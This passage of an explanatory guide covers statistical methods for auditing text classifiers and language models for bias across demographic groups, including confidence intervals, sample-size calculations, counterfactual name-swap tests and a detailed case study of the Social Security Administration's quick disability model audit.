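| Precision | 71% | 78% | 70% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Base rates explain most of the difference in precision between age groups. Misuse was less common among older patients, and the classifier's error rates were similar for both groups.

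They can't explain the difference between Black and white patients. Misuse was more common among Black patients, so equal error rates would have produced higher precision for them, about 82 percent. Precision was lower because the classifier wrongly flagged Black patients almost twice as often. The false positive rates are only about 1 percentage point apart, and Afshar and colleagues describe them as similar, but each group had more than 5,700 patients without recorded misuse, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 150 Black patients and 80 white patients. Some of these flags may have been correct, since patients may have under-reported drug use on the questionnaires.

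The false negative rates were almost identical, and Afshar and colleagues argue that these are the rates that matter for screening. That is reasonable if a flag leads only to a confidential conversation. But if the flag puts a note about suspected drug misuse in the patient's record, the extra false positives among Black patients are a serious problem.

### How certain a gap is

The 10,000 claims are a sample, and another year's claims would give slightly different rates. For a rate r measured on n people, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

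r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

For the false negative rate, n is the number of people who qualify. Group B has 300, so its rate of 35 percent has a margin of about 5 points either way. With 30 qualifying people, the margin would be 17 points. The false positive rate is more precise, with a margin of 1 point, because n is the number of people in group B who don't qualify, which is 1,700.

To get the margin for a gap, the agency squares the two groups' margins, adds them and takes the square root. For the false negative rates this is √(1.8² + 5.4²), or 5.7 points, so the true gap is probably between 9 and 21 points. If the agency had tested only a tenth of the claims and found the same rates, the interval would run from −3 to 33 points, too wide to show whether group B was worse off. Adding back the rest of group A's claims would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes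 from the 30 qualifying people in group B.

The agency should compare this interval with the limit it set before testing. If the limit is 5 points, an interval of 9 to 21 is a clear failure. A measured gap of 2 points with a margin of 6 is inconclusive, because the true gap could be as large as 8.

Checking whether two groups' intervals overlap is less reliable than calculating an interval for the gap between their error rates. SMART-AI missed 22 percent of women with substance misuse (interval 17 to 27 percent) and 16 percent of men (13 to 19 percent). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that the classifier did miss women more often.

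Bootstrapping can produce an interval for any measure, including those with no simple formula. The agency draws 2,000 claims at random from group B's 2,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for group A's 8,000 claims and calculates the gap between the groups. After 1,000 repetitions, it discards the lowest 25 gaps and the highest 25, and the range of the rest is the 95 percent interval. If some people made several claims, the agency should draw people instead of claims, because errors on one person's claims are likely to be related.

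Bootstrapping can't show the uncertainty in a group's error rate when the sample contains no errors for that group. In the Sydney study, the model wrongly flagged none of the 388 older patients who had not injected drugs. Every repetition therefore gave a false positive rate of zero, and the published interval runs from zero to zero. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could be almost 1 percent.

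### How many cases a test needs

An agency can calculate in advance how many qualifying people it needs from each group. To detect a difference between false negative rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number per group is

(1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. If the true rates are 17 and 32 percent, the agency needs about 128 qualifying people per group. To find that many, it will need about 850 files from each group if 15 percent of claims qualify, and about 12,800 if 1 percent do. Smaller gaps require many more people, and distinguishing 20 from 25 percent takes about 1,100 qualifying people per group.

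If the files already exist, the agency can instead calculate the smallest gap it could reliably detect with them. With all 10,000 claims in the example, that gap is about 7 points. With only 1,000, it is about 24 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there is no gap. Roy and colleagues note that a clean result in any audit may mean either that there is no gap or that the group was too small for the test to find one.

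Some groups are too small for ordinary tests. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a small group's flag rate must be before it counts as evidence of bias, and the same reasoning works for missed cases. Suppose the classifier misses 20 percent of qualifying people overall. In a group with 5 qualifying people, it would have to miss at least 4 before a test for excess misses reached the usual 5 percent significance level. It would have to miss at least 5 in a group with 10 qualifying people, and at least 16 in a group with 50. For a very small group, the agency can combine several years of files or have someone read every missed case.

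### Testing many groups at once

An agency that compares four measures across five pairs of groups makes 20 comparisons. If the classifier treated everyone equally and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one gap looked significant at the 5 percent level.

A common correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, uses each comparison's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two groups' true rates were equal. The agency ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position k a limit of 0.05 × k / 20. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and treats that gap, and every gap with a smaller p-value, as real. Suppose the smallest four p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so only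 the first two gaps count as real, whereas all four would without the correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real gaps harder to detect, a serious drawback in a test meant to protect people. The best compromise is to choose a few main comparisons in advance, such as the false negative rate by sex, race and type of disability, and treat any other gap as a hypothesis to test on new files. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patient groups on whom clinical models disagree, recommends reporting statistical power and any such correction alongside the estimates. In its own data, the clearest result was for a broad group of heart patients, and results for smaller combined groups were less certain.

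Ranking gaps by size is a poor substitute for these steps, because small groups tend to produce large gaps by chance. Roy and colleagues ran an audit on artificial data for 16 diseases, with patients grouped in 15 ways. The size of a gap was only moderately related to how often it was significant (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

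### Whether adding notes widens a gap

An agency that already makes predictions from structured records can test whether adding free text makes errors more unequal by comparing the model's errors with and without the text. Field and colleagues did this for a county that uses a risk model to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. One version used 818 items from structured records, and the other also used 1,000 words from the past year's caseworker notes. The researchers tested both on 14,417 cases and flagged the riskiest 25 percent. Because a flag can lead to an investigation, the false positive rate is the main concern.

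| False positive rate | Records only | Records and notes |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: Black children | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| All cases: white children | 19.7% | 20.0% |
| Cases with notes: Black children | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| Cases with notes: white children | 30.7% | 37.4% |

Across all cases, adding notes slightly narrowed the gap, and Field and colleagues found little evidence that text made racial bias worse. But only 4,133 of the cases had notes, and among those the gap grew from 2.7 to 6.2 points. The model treated having notes as a sign of risk, and because it flagged a fixed share of cases, flagging more families with notes meant flagging fewer without them. A county that relied on the overall figures would miss the effect on families who had already had contact with the agency.

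The published margin for the 6.2-point gap is about 0.1 points, but it covers only the variation from resampling the training data, not the chance involved in which families were in the test. That chance adds a margin of about 3.5 points if the cases are independent, and more if the test includes siblings from the same report. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The overall results also show the conflict between measures in real data. When the model used notes, the false positive rates were almost equal, but precision was 38 percent for Black children and 28 percent for white children because the county removed Black children from home more often. If some of those removals were biased, the higher precision for Black children is partly due to errors in the labels.

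Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) reached a similar conclusion about text in homelessness services, but on much weaker evidence. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, they used language models to predict which of four levels of housing each of 471 clients would reach. For each outcome, they compared each group's share of correct predictions with the share for all clients, then averaged the gaps. Adding summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced the average gap from 7.1 to 2.1 points in a fine-tuned model, but raised it from 2.8 to 4.4 points and from 1.2 to 3.9 in two models without fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that the notes did not appear to add bias beyond what was already present in predictions from the structured records.

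Averaging each group's difference from the overall rate gives a smaller number than the gap between groups. In the 10,000-claim example, the classifier finds 78 percent of qualifying people overall, 80 percent in group A and 65 percent in group B. The groups differ from the overall rate by 2 and 13 points, an average of 7.5 points, which is half the 15-point gap between them.

The test was also too small to show whether the notes helped or harmed any group. It used 15 percent of the clients, or about 70 people, and the data had roughly four men for every woman, so the test included about 14 women across four outcomes. For an outcome that four women reached, changing one prediction would move the rate by 25 points. When the researchers added a prompt about each client's earlier housing to the fine-tuned model with summaries, the largest difference rose from 9.7 to 47 points, but a few changed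 predictions could have caused that increase. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They caution that their notes were short and heavily redacted, and that longer, more detailed notes might have a different effect.

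## Changing names and words to see whether the output moves

In a counterfactual test, the tester runs the same text through the classifier twice, changing only a group marker, such as "Mr" to "Mrs", and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than the classifier's ordinary variation, the marker must be the cause. An agency can run this test without the correct labels, the record of each person's group, and the sample of often more than a thousand qualifying people that it needs to count errors by group. The test is narrower than an error count, since it shows only whether the classifier treats two people differently when their files are otherwise the same.

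### Running the test

1. Choose a few hundred real files at random, so that the test includes the spelling mistakes, pasted text and missing pages that occur in live use.
2. Make one version of each file for each group, and change every word that depends on the marker. For sex, that means titles, first names, pronouns and words such as "widow".
3. Make a control version with a different name from the same group. If changing "John" to "Peter" moves the score as much as changing "John" to "Joan", the cause is the new name and not the person's sex.
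4. Run each version several times if the classifier can give different answers to the same text, as prompted large language models often do.
5. Compare the decisions, then the scores.

Suppose an agency tests a prompted model that flags claims for a fast track, using 400 files. When it runs identical text twice, the decision differs for 24 files, with 12 gaining the flag and 12 losing it. When it runs a male and a female version of each file, the decision differs for 40. The model flags only the male version in 30 of these and only the female version in 10. The flag rate is therefore 5 percentage points higher for the male versions (20 of 400), with a margin of error of about 3 points. If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in 1,000 tests. Reporting that sex changed 10 percent of decisions would be misleading, because 6 percent change even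 when the text is identical.

Comparing only decisions can hide a shift in scores. Suppose the female versions score 2 points lower on average, and the threshold for a flag is 60. Only files that score just above 60 in the male version will lose their flag, and the sample may contain as few as three of them. If the agency later lowers the threshold to 45, where more files cluster, many more women will lose a flag because of the same 2 points.

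As with error counts, finding "no significant difference" is not enough for a classifier to pass. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, dealt with this by setting a limit in advance. The study gave eight current language models 192 invented profiles, including applicants for legal aid, and changed only the surname, using some typical of Chile's upper class and others that were common. A model passed if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores lay within 0.10 standard deviations of zero.

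Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Nano did not, because its interval ran from 6.9 points lower for upper-class surnames to 4.4 points higher, which is too wide to rule out an effect in either direction. Llama 4 Maverick gave upper-class surnames significantly higher scores, but only by 0.15 points. Qwen 3.7 Max passed, but compared with profiles that had no name, it scored those with an upper-class or common surname about 3 points lower and those with a rare surname nearly 6 points lower. A tester who compared only upper-class surnames with nameless profiles would have mistaken the 3-point drop for an effect of class.

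### Why it suits early testing

In the previous section, distinguishing false negative rates of 20 and 25 percent took about 1,100 qualifying people per group, all with reliable labels. In the example above, 400 unlabeled files were enough to detect a 5-point difference in flag rates, because each file served as its own comparison. The tester also assigns the group, so it doesn't matter that the agency's records omit race.

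The test works on a supplier's system that the agency can only query, such as the closed condition matcher in Australia. Running two versions of 400 files ten times each takes 8,000 queries, which a script can send in a day or less. If the agency can't lawfully send claimants' files to the supplier, it can use invented ones, though these tend to be tidier than real files.

### Summaries of social care records

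Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a test of this kind on social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, taken from real records at a London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling in each text and then rewrite it to describe someone of the other sex. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from words such as "man" and "woman", the same number of words in each sentence. After Rickman discarded the pairs that failed, 617 people remained.

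Four language models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. This produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (Press reports, including Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025), wrongly give the number of pairs as 29,616.)

| Model | Physical health words (female / male versions) | Mental health words (female / male versions) | Main finding |
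|---|---|---|---|
| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | More subjective words, such as "rude", for men |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | Slightly more positive tone for men |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | No significant difference |
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | More health words for men |

Gemma's summaries contained the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis, so Gemma had mostly left out women's conditions rather than made up conditions for men.

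The counts in the table combine six summaries of each text, so they aren't independent, and the significance tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. But Gemma showed the same pattern on about 400 synthetic case notes, and Llama 3 again showed no difference.

Rickman also tested the measuring tools. One of three programs for measuring tone rated the male and female versions of the original records differently, before any model had summarized them. Rickman dropped it because its bias would have looked like bias in the summaries.

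The study tested summaries that officials read, not a classifier, and it did not measure how much care anyone received. A social worker who reads about a woman's "health complications" may underestimate her needs but may correct that impression on a visit, whereas a classifier that processes only the summary gets no further information. An agency that feeds machine-written summaries to a classifier should therefore swap the markers in the original file and test the summarizing and classifying steps together.

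### Labels added to emergency cases

For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote emergency cases that did not mention the patient's background, then added labels such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". They asked the models how urgent each version of a case was, what further tests the patient needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to order a mental health assessment.

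The final study, published in 2025, was larger. It tested nine models on 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients labeled high-income. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

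A changed recommendation can be reasonable, since a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. The researchers therefore compared the models' answers with physicians' judgments and with the models' answers to the unlabeled cases, and concluded that clinical reasoning did not support differences this large.

The direction of the effect can vary. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness and ran every version ten times. In this study, the models recommended mental health referrals less often for some labeled groups, by 7.7 percentage points for homeless patients and 12.2 points for Black transgender women. An agency can't assume that a bias found in one set of cases will appear in its own, or that it will run in the same direction.

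The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. A benefits agency therefore has reason to include sparse and ambiguous files in its test, because testing only complete files may understate how much the model's output changes.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset, with and without openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3 percent. But they ran the models at a setting that can change answers even when the text is identical, and they don't report how often that happened. Some edited questions also contradicted themselves. One introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman. The published rates for the six models range from 16.0 to 59.3 percent and average 36 percent,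 which doesn't match the overall figure of 20.3 percent. The study shows that the answers were unstable, but not how much of the instability was due to race or sex.

The other half of the study is more useful as a model for agencies, because it tested changes that should affect the answer. Each model had to rewrite a case with the smallest plausible change that would make a different answer correct, and then answer the new version. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In 385 of the failures, the model made a change but its answer stayed the same. A classifier that gives every file the same score will pass any test that swaps names. Testers should therefore add a few edits that should change the output, such as deleting the diagnosis.

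### Filling in blanks

Researchers also test the language model underlying a classifier by giving it a sentence with a missing word and comparing the probabilities of different words. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) had a model trained on scientific papers complete a note about where a patient who "became belligerent and violent" was sent. The model filled in "hospital" when the note said "white" and "prison" when it said "black".

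Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly a model linked medical conditions to men or women. Their score was

log (probability of "man" with the condition in the sentence / probability of "man" with the condition blanked out)

If mentioning hypertension raises the probability of "man" from 32 to 40 percent, the score is log(1.25), or 0.22. Researchers calculated the same score for words for women and compared the two. The scientific model had significant differences in two of eight topics. After further training on notes from a Boston hospital, it had significant differences in seven, mostly toward men. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but the hospital's discharge notes mentioned it more often for men.

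The researchers then built 57 classifiers on the hospital model. The share of true cases found differed significantly between men and women in 13 of them, and eight of those favored men. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences.

Other early studies used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* (Straw and Callison-Burch, 2020) found that psychiatric terms were closer to some demographic labels than to others. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found gender bias in two clinical models, with less in the newer one.

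Soetan's *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines whether such associations come from the training notes. ClinicalBERT is a 2019 model trained on the same Boston hospital's records. Soetan took 98 sentences from those records, inserted eight combinations of race and sex, and compared the probability the model gave each word with how often that word appeared in each group's notes. Of 32 significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from those in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

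Soetan concludes that the model creates most of the bias itself, so balancing the training data is unlikely to remove it. The evidence for this is weak. The detailed tables list only 17 of the 32 results. All the word rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 words, so a single extra "agitated" could turn a contradiction into a match. The audit better supports a more modest claim, that counting words in the training notes is a poor way to predict a model's associations.

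### Why these scores say little about a finished classifier

A biased language model does not always produce a biased classifier, so an agency cannot rely on testing the model alone. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased by a standard measure, trained an application on each version, and recorded the gaps in its errors between groups. One application detected hate speech, and another worked out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the embedding score and the error gap rose together in a few conditions, but in most there was no correlation or a negative one.

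One reason is that developers add training cases, labels and a threshold after they choose the language model. A classifier learns to use whatever predicts its labels. It may never use the link between "man" and hypertension, and training on past decisions can introduce a bias that the language model never had.

Later studies found a closer link in some circumstances. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that some scores correlated strongly with bias in a classifier that reads people's biographies and others much less strongly, partly because the results depended on the wording of the test sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong correlation, but the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the language model was measured on different data from the application.

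*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), a reply to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, used the same words to test the embeddings and the application. It found moderate to high correlations between the two bias scores in the pronoun task, but little or none in the hate speech task. Even when the embedding score was zero, a gap remained in the pronoun task. These results are fair evidence that mismatched word lists explain some of the original finding, but an agency would still have to find out whether its own task is more like the pronoun task or the hate speech task.

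These experiments used small, older models. Abdullah X repeated the comparison on current models by asking them to guess a person's social status from a surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with upper-class surnames 62 percentage points more likely to have high status than people with common surnames, but its average scores for the two sets of applicants differed by only 0.01 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between guesses and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this result can't rule out a strong link. A comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair gave a correlation of 0.07, which makes a strong link less likely.

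Blank-filling can still suggest which words to swap. If a model links "refused" to one group, the tester can replace "refused" with "declined" in a claim, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the classifier's score moves.

### What the test can miss

Changing the name on a file is an imperfect test for ethnic bias. A surname can suggest class as well as ancestry, so if the score changes, the tester can't tell which one caused it. The rest of the file also contains clues to ethnicity, as Adam and colleagues showed when they predicted race from notes that contained no words for race. A classifier that relies on a claimant's neighborhood or church will pass a test that changes only the name. The tester can change those details too, but each extra edit makes it harder to say that the two files describe the same case.

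Some swapped files are impossible or describe a different situation. Rickman removed records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable case. These may be the files in which unequal treatment would do the most harm. The agency has to test them by counting errors by group instead.

A classifier can pass every swap test and still miss more people in one group because that group's files contain less evidence. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with back injuries all qualify for a fast track. The classifier gives 40 points for a diagnosis and 30 for a scan, and flags claims that score at least 60. Doctors ordered scans for 80 of the men and 55 of the women.

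| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a scan (70 points, flagged) | 80 | 55 |
| Files without a scan (40 points, missed) | 20 | 45 |
| Decisions that change when the tester swaps the sex | 0 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 45% |

The classifier does not use sex, so swapping it never changes a score, but the classifier misses more than twice as many women as men. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their classifiers' lower detection rates among Black and Hispanic patients, who may use health care less and so have less information in their records.

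Once an error count has revealed the gap, a different edit can help explain it. If the tester adds a scan report to every file that lacks one, 45 women and 20 men gain a flag, and the gap disappears. This suggests that the missing scans caused the gap, although the agency would still need to find out why doctors ordered fewer scans for women.

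## An audit in full: Social Security's quick disability model

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a text classifier to speed up disability claims nationwide since 2008. In 2023 the research company Abt Associates completed an audit of the model for SSA. *An Investigation on Bias in the Quick Disability Determinations Model* (Prenovitz and colleagues, 2023) found that the model missed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, but the auditors could not establish whether the model itself was biased.

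### What the model does

A local SSA office sends each disability application to a state office, where an examiner decides whether the person's condition qualifies. Before that decision, the model scores the application to identify claims that an examiner is very likely to approve and for which medical evidence will be easy to get. The Social Security Administration (2024) bases the scores on data from application forms that millions of people completed. More than 99 percent of the model's inputs are terms from text, but one of the few other inputs could still have a large effect on the score.

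An experienced examiner receives each flagged case within one working day, while other cases may wait until someone is free. Examiners apply the same standard to both. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the model flagged 148,102 of 2.1 million cases in fiscal year 2020. The median flagged case took 13 days, compared with 100 days for the rest.

Applicants lose out when the model misses them, and many applicants have little time. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) examined 537 approved claims the model had flagged, and 46 of those applicants died before their payments could start.

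However, a faster decision doesn't always lead to a faster payment. Of SSA's two disability programs, Disability Insurance is for people with a sufficient work history, who must by law wait several months before payments begin. Of the 283 people in the inspector general's sample who qualified only for this program, 123 were still in the waiting period when they were approved. Supplemental Security Income, for people with low incomes, has no waiting period, so a missed flag in that program is more likely to delay a payment.

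### How the audit counted missed claims

Abt began with 5.5 million claimants. SSA had race on record for about 60 percent of the adults and 17 percent of the children, and Abt predicted it for the rest with a method that uses names. The results for children therefore depend mostly on predicted race.

Comparing flag rates alone would not have been enough to show whether the model was biased against adults. In fiscal year 2020 it flagged 11.6 percent of children's cases and 6.3 percent of adults', but some conditions that qualify a child are very easy to prove. In the inspector general's sample, 74 of the 537 approved claims were for babies who weighed less than 1,200 grams at birth.

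Abt therefore restricted its main comparison to the 557,353 claims that examiners had approved quickly, about a tenth of the total. A quick approval shows in hindsight that a claim was strong and easy to document, which is what the model is supposed to detect. The model's false negative rate is the share of these claims that it failed to flag for fast-tracking.

The people Abt counted as missed got a quick decision anyway, so most of them lost little. They stand in for people with similar claims who did have to wait, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that they represent that group well. The substitution can fail in two ways, as this invented example shows.

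| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with strong, easily documented claims | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and approved quickly | 80 | 60 |
| Missed, but approved quickly anyway | 10 | 10 |
| Missed, and approved after a long wait | 10 | 15 |
| Missed, and wrongly refused | 0 | 15 |
| False negative rate among quick approvals | 10 / 90 = 11% | 10 / 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate among all strong claims | 20 / 100 = 20% | 40 / 100 = 40% |

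The true gap is 20 percentage points, but a comparison of quick approvals shows only 3, partly because it leaves out applicants who were wrongly refused. If examiners are biased against a group, the audit will omit some of the people the process treated worst. A model trained on earlier decisions may well miss the same people.

The rest comes from the long waits. A flag moves a claim to the front of the queue, so the flag itself helps determine which approvals are quick. Examiners decided 45.5 percent of flagged cases within ten days in fiscal year 2020, but only 1.2 percent of unflagged ones. Part of that difference must come from the model picking easier cases, but some missed claims probably dropped out of the comparison only because they spent weeks in the queue. This can distort the gap between groups in either direction. If most of the missed claims that waited had been group A's, the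 audit would have overstated group B's disadvantage.

Wrong refusals could be common. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) estimates that 48 percent of initial refusals that people appeal end in approval. An initial refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't qualify, although the 48 percent isn't an error rate, partly because people's health can worsen before the appeal. Anderson and Hartig's *Do Vulnerable Groups Experience Differences Navigating the Disability Determination Process?* outlines a study of whether outcomes differ by race, sex, rural residence and English literacy, which would help to show how much bias can't be seen in a sample of approvals.

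SSA could also use deaths as a partial check that doesn't depend on examiners' decisions. Koudou and Dely followed adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and were eventually approved. Within a year of applying, 32.1 percent of those with flagged claims had died, compared with 4.5 percent of the others, so the model clearly finds many very sick people. To test it for bias, SSA could take everyone who died within a year of applying, including people it had refused, and compare the share the model had flagged in each racial group. SSA would learn little from this test about conditions that seldom kill quickly, and some of the deaths would be unrelated to the claimed disability.

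### The gaps

Among quick approvals, the model flagged Black applicants 9 to 13 percentage points less often than white applicants, depending on the claimant population. The gap for Hispanic applicants was 5 to 9 points. For every 10,000 quick approvals of Black applicants, the model therefore missed 900 to 1,300 more than if it had flagged them at the same rate as white applicants.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in a sample of more than half a million claims. Errors in predicted race are a bigger concern, especially for children. Random errors would have made the gaps look smaller, but the errors may not be random, because how people write may be related to both their names and their chance of being flagged.

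Flag rates also varied by age, and they differed far more between medical conditions than between racial groups. Differences between conditions can produce a racial gap even if the model treats everyone with the same condition alike. Suppose it flags 90 percent of quick approvals for cancer and 50 percent of all others. If cancer accounts for 45 percent of one group's quick approvals and 25 percent of another's, the model flags 68 percent of the first group's and 60 percent of the second's.

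Even if this explained an 8-point gap, the gap would still be harmful because the second group would miss out on more fast tracks. Examiners quickly approved every claim in the comparison, so the evidence for the other conditions was evidently not hard to find.

### The search for causes

Abt first looked at obstacles people face when they apply. These explained only 1 to 4 points of the gaps, which is less than half of even the smallest gap between Black and white applicants.

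The auditors also found that the model weighted correct and misspelled versions of the same term differently. Suppose "leukemia" adds 50 points to a score, "chemotherapy" adds 20, and the threshold is 60. An application with both words scores 70, and the model flags it. If "lukemia" was rare in the training data and adds only 15 points, an applicant with the same illness who spells it that way scores 35 and waits.

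This would put a group at a disadvantage if its members misspelled medical terms more often, perhaps because they learned English as adults or had nobody to help with the form. The weights alone don't show how much of the racial gap is due to spelling, which also depends on how often each group makes these mistakes and how often a mistake pushes a score below the threshold. Some misspellings might have higher weights than the correct word if, by chance, most of the people who made them won approval.

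The auditors' other finding was that people with cancer made up 5 percent of applicants but 38 percent of quick approvals. They took this as a sign of possible overfitting, which happens when a model learns the details of its training cases so closely that it does worse on cases unlike them. A model trained on many successful cancer claims may recognize dozens of cancer terms but few of the words that distinguish severe heart failure from a milder case.

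The imbalance does not prove overfitting, because even a well-built model would flag many cancer claims. The name of the disease is nearly enough to decide the claim, while an examiner learns much less from "depression" on a form. If both percentages apply to the whole audit, roughly three in four applicants with cancer won quick approval, compared with about one in 15 of the others. SSA could check for overfitting by training a second version without the cancer claims and testing both versions on recent claims for other conditions. If the second version found more of the quick approvals with the same number of false flags, the cancer claims had been making the first version worse at judging other conditions.

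### What the auditors could not settle

Abt could not determine whether the differences came from bias in the model or from something earlier, such as unequal access to doctors or to help with the form, which affects what an application contains before the model scores it. The Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project* also calls the study inconclusive, but then attributes to Abt the firmer conclusion that the process "is not the source" of the differences because it begins with a completed application.

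That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can score two equally strong applications differently. Applicants make the spelling mistakes, but the weights on misspelled words are part of the model, and SSA could change them without changing how people apply. If the study could not establish whether the model was biased, it also could not rule out bias.

The auditors gave SSA several options for reducing the differences, and their findings suggest that SSA could start with spelling, the easiest problem to fix. It could correct misspelled medical terms before scoring them, without knowing anyone's race. It would need to check the corrections, since software might change the name of a rare disease to that of a common one.

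Improving the model on conditions other than cancer would be harder. SSA could train a separate model for them, or give them more weight in training, but the extra flags might be wrong more often. A wrong flag does fairly little harm, because an examiner reviews the claim sooner and can still refuse it. SSA has raised its target for flagged claims before, from 3.8 percent of cases in fiscal year 2009 to 6.5 percent in 2015, and Koudou and Dely report that it did so without making decisions less accurate.

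If SSA kept the target fixed, however, extra flags for heart failure or mental illness would mean fewer for cancer. Some people with cancer would wait longer, so the agency would have to decide whether to raise the target instead. Neither change would help someone whose form leaves out the most important symptom. That person needs help with the application, or an examiner who asks about symptoms missing from the form.

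### What earlier checks could have caught

SSA piloted the model in its Boston region in August 2006 and finished introducing it nationally in February 2008. The region covers the six New England states, which have smaller Black and Hispanic populations than the country as a whole, so the pilot was poorly suited to finding racial gaps. But the pilot could have exposed the spelling problem if a tester had corrected the medical terms in a few hundred applications and compared the scores before and after.

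The concentration on cancer was visible by 2009. The SSA Office of the Inspector General drew a random sample of 575 flagged claims and listed the 15 most common diagnoses among the 537 that examiners approved. Nine of the 15 were cancers, which accounted for 218 claims, or 41 percent of the approvals. The list included autism and Down syndrome but no psychiatric illness such as schizophrenia. The auditors were checking whether SSA processed and paid the claims promptly, and they did not discuss the mix of diagnoses as a possible problem.

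The auditors concluded that the process was working as intended, partly because examiners approved 93 percent of the flagged claims. That figure is the model's precision. To count the claims the model missed, they would also have needed a sample of claims it had not flagged.

Such a sample would not have had to be much larger than the 575 claims that the inspector general examined. If the model missed 30 percent of quick approvals in one group and 40 percent in another, about 360 quick approvals from each group, or roughly 720 in all, would have been enough to detect the gap four times out of five. SSA could have drawn these claims from adults whose race it had on record, although those adults may not have been typical.

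Routine monitoring didn't fill the gap. According to Koudou and Dely, SSA tracks the share of cases that the model flags and how long those cases take, and looks into questions from disability organizations. Neither measure compares groups. The overall share of flagged cases could have hidden a change for the worse if extra flags for one group offset lost flags for another.

A count in 2009 would have shown SSA the gap 14 years sooner, and SSA has retrained the model many times since. The count would not have shown whether the cause lay in the model or earlier in the process, but Abt couldn't determine that either, even with data on 5.5 million claimants.

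### What Social Security has done since

SSA has announced no change to the model in response to the audit. Its account of the study lists no follow-up and names no option it adopted. The Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* describes the model as still in national use and still being refined. Routine refinement could have narrowed or widened the gaps, and only another count by group would show which.

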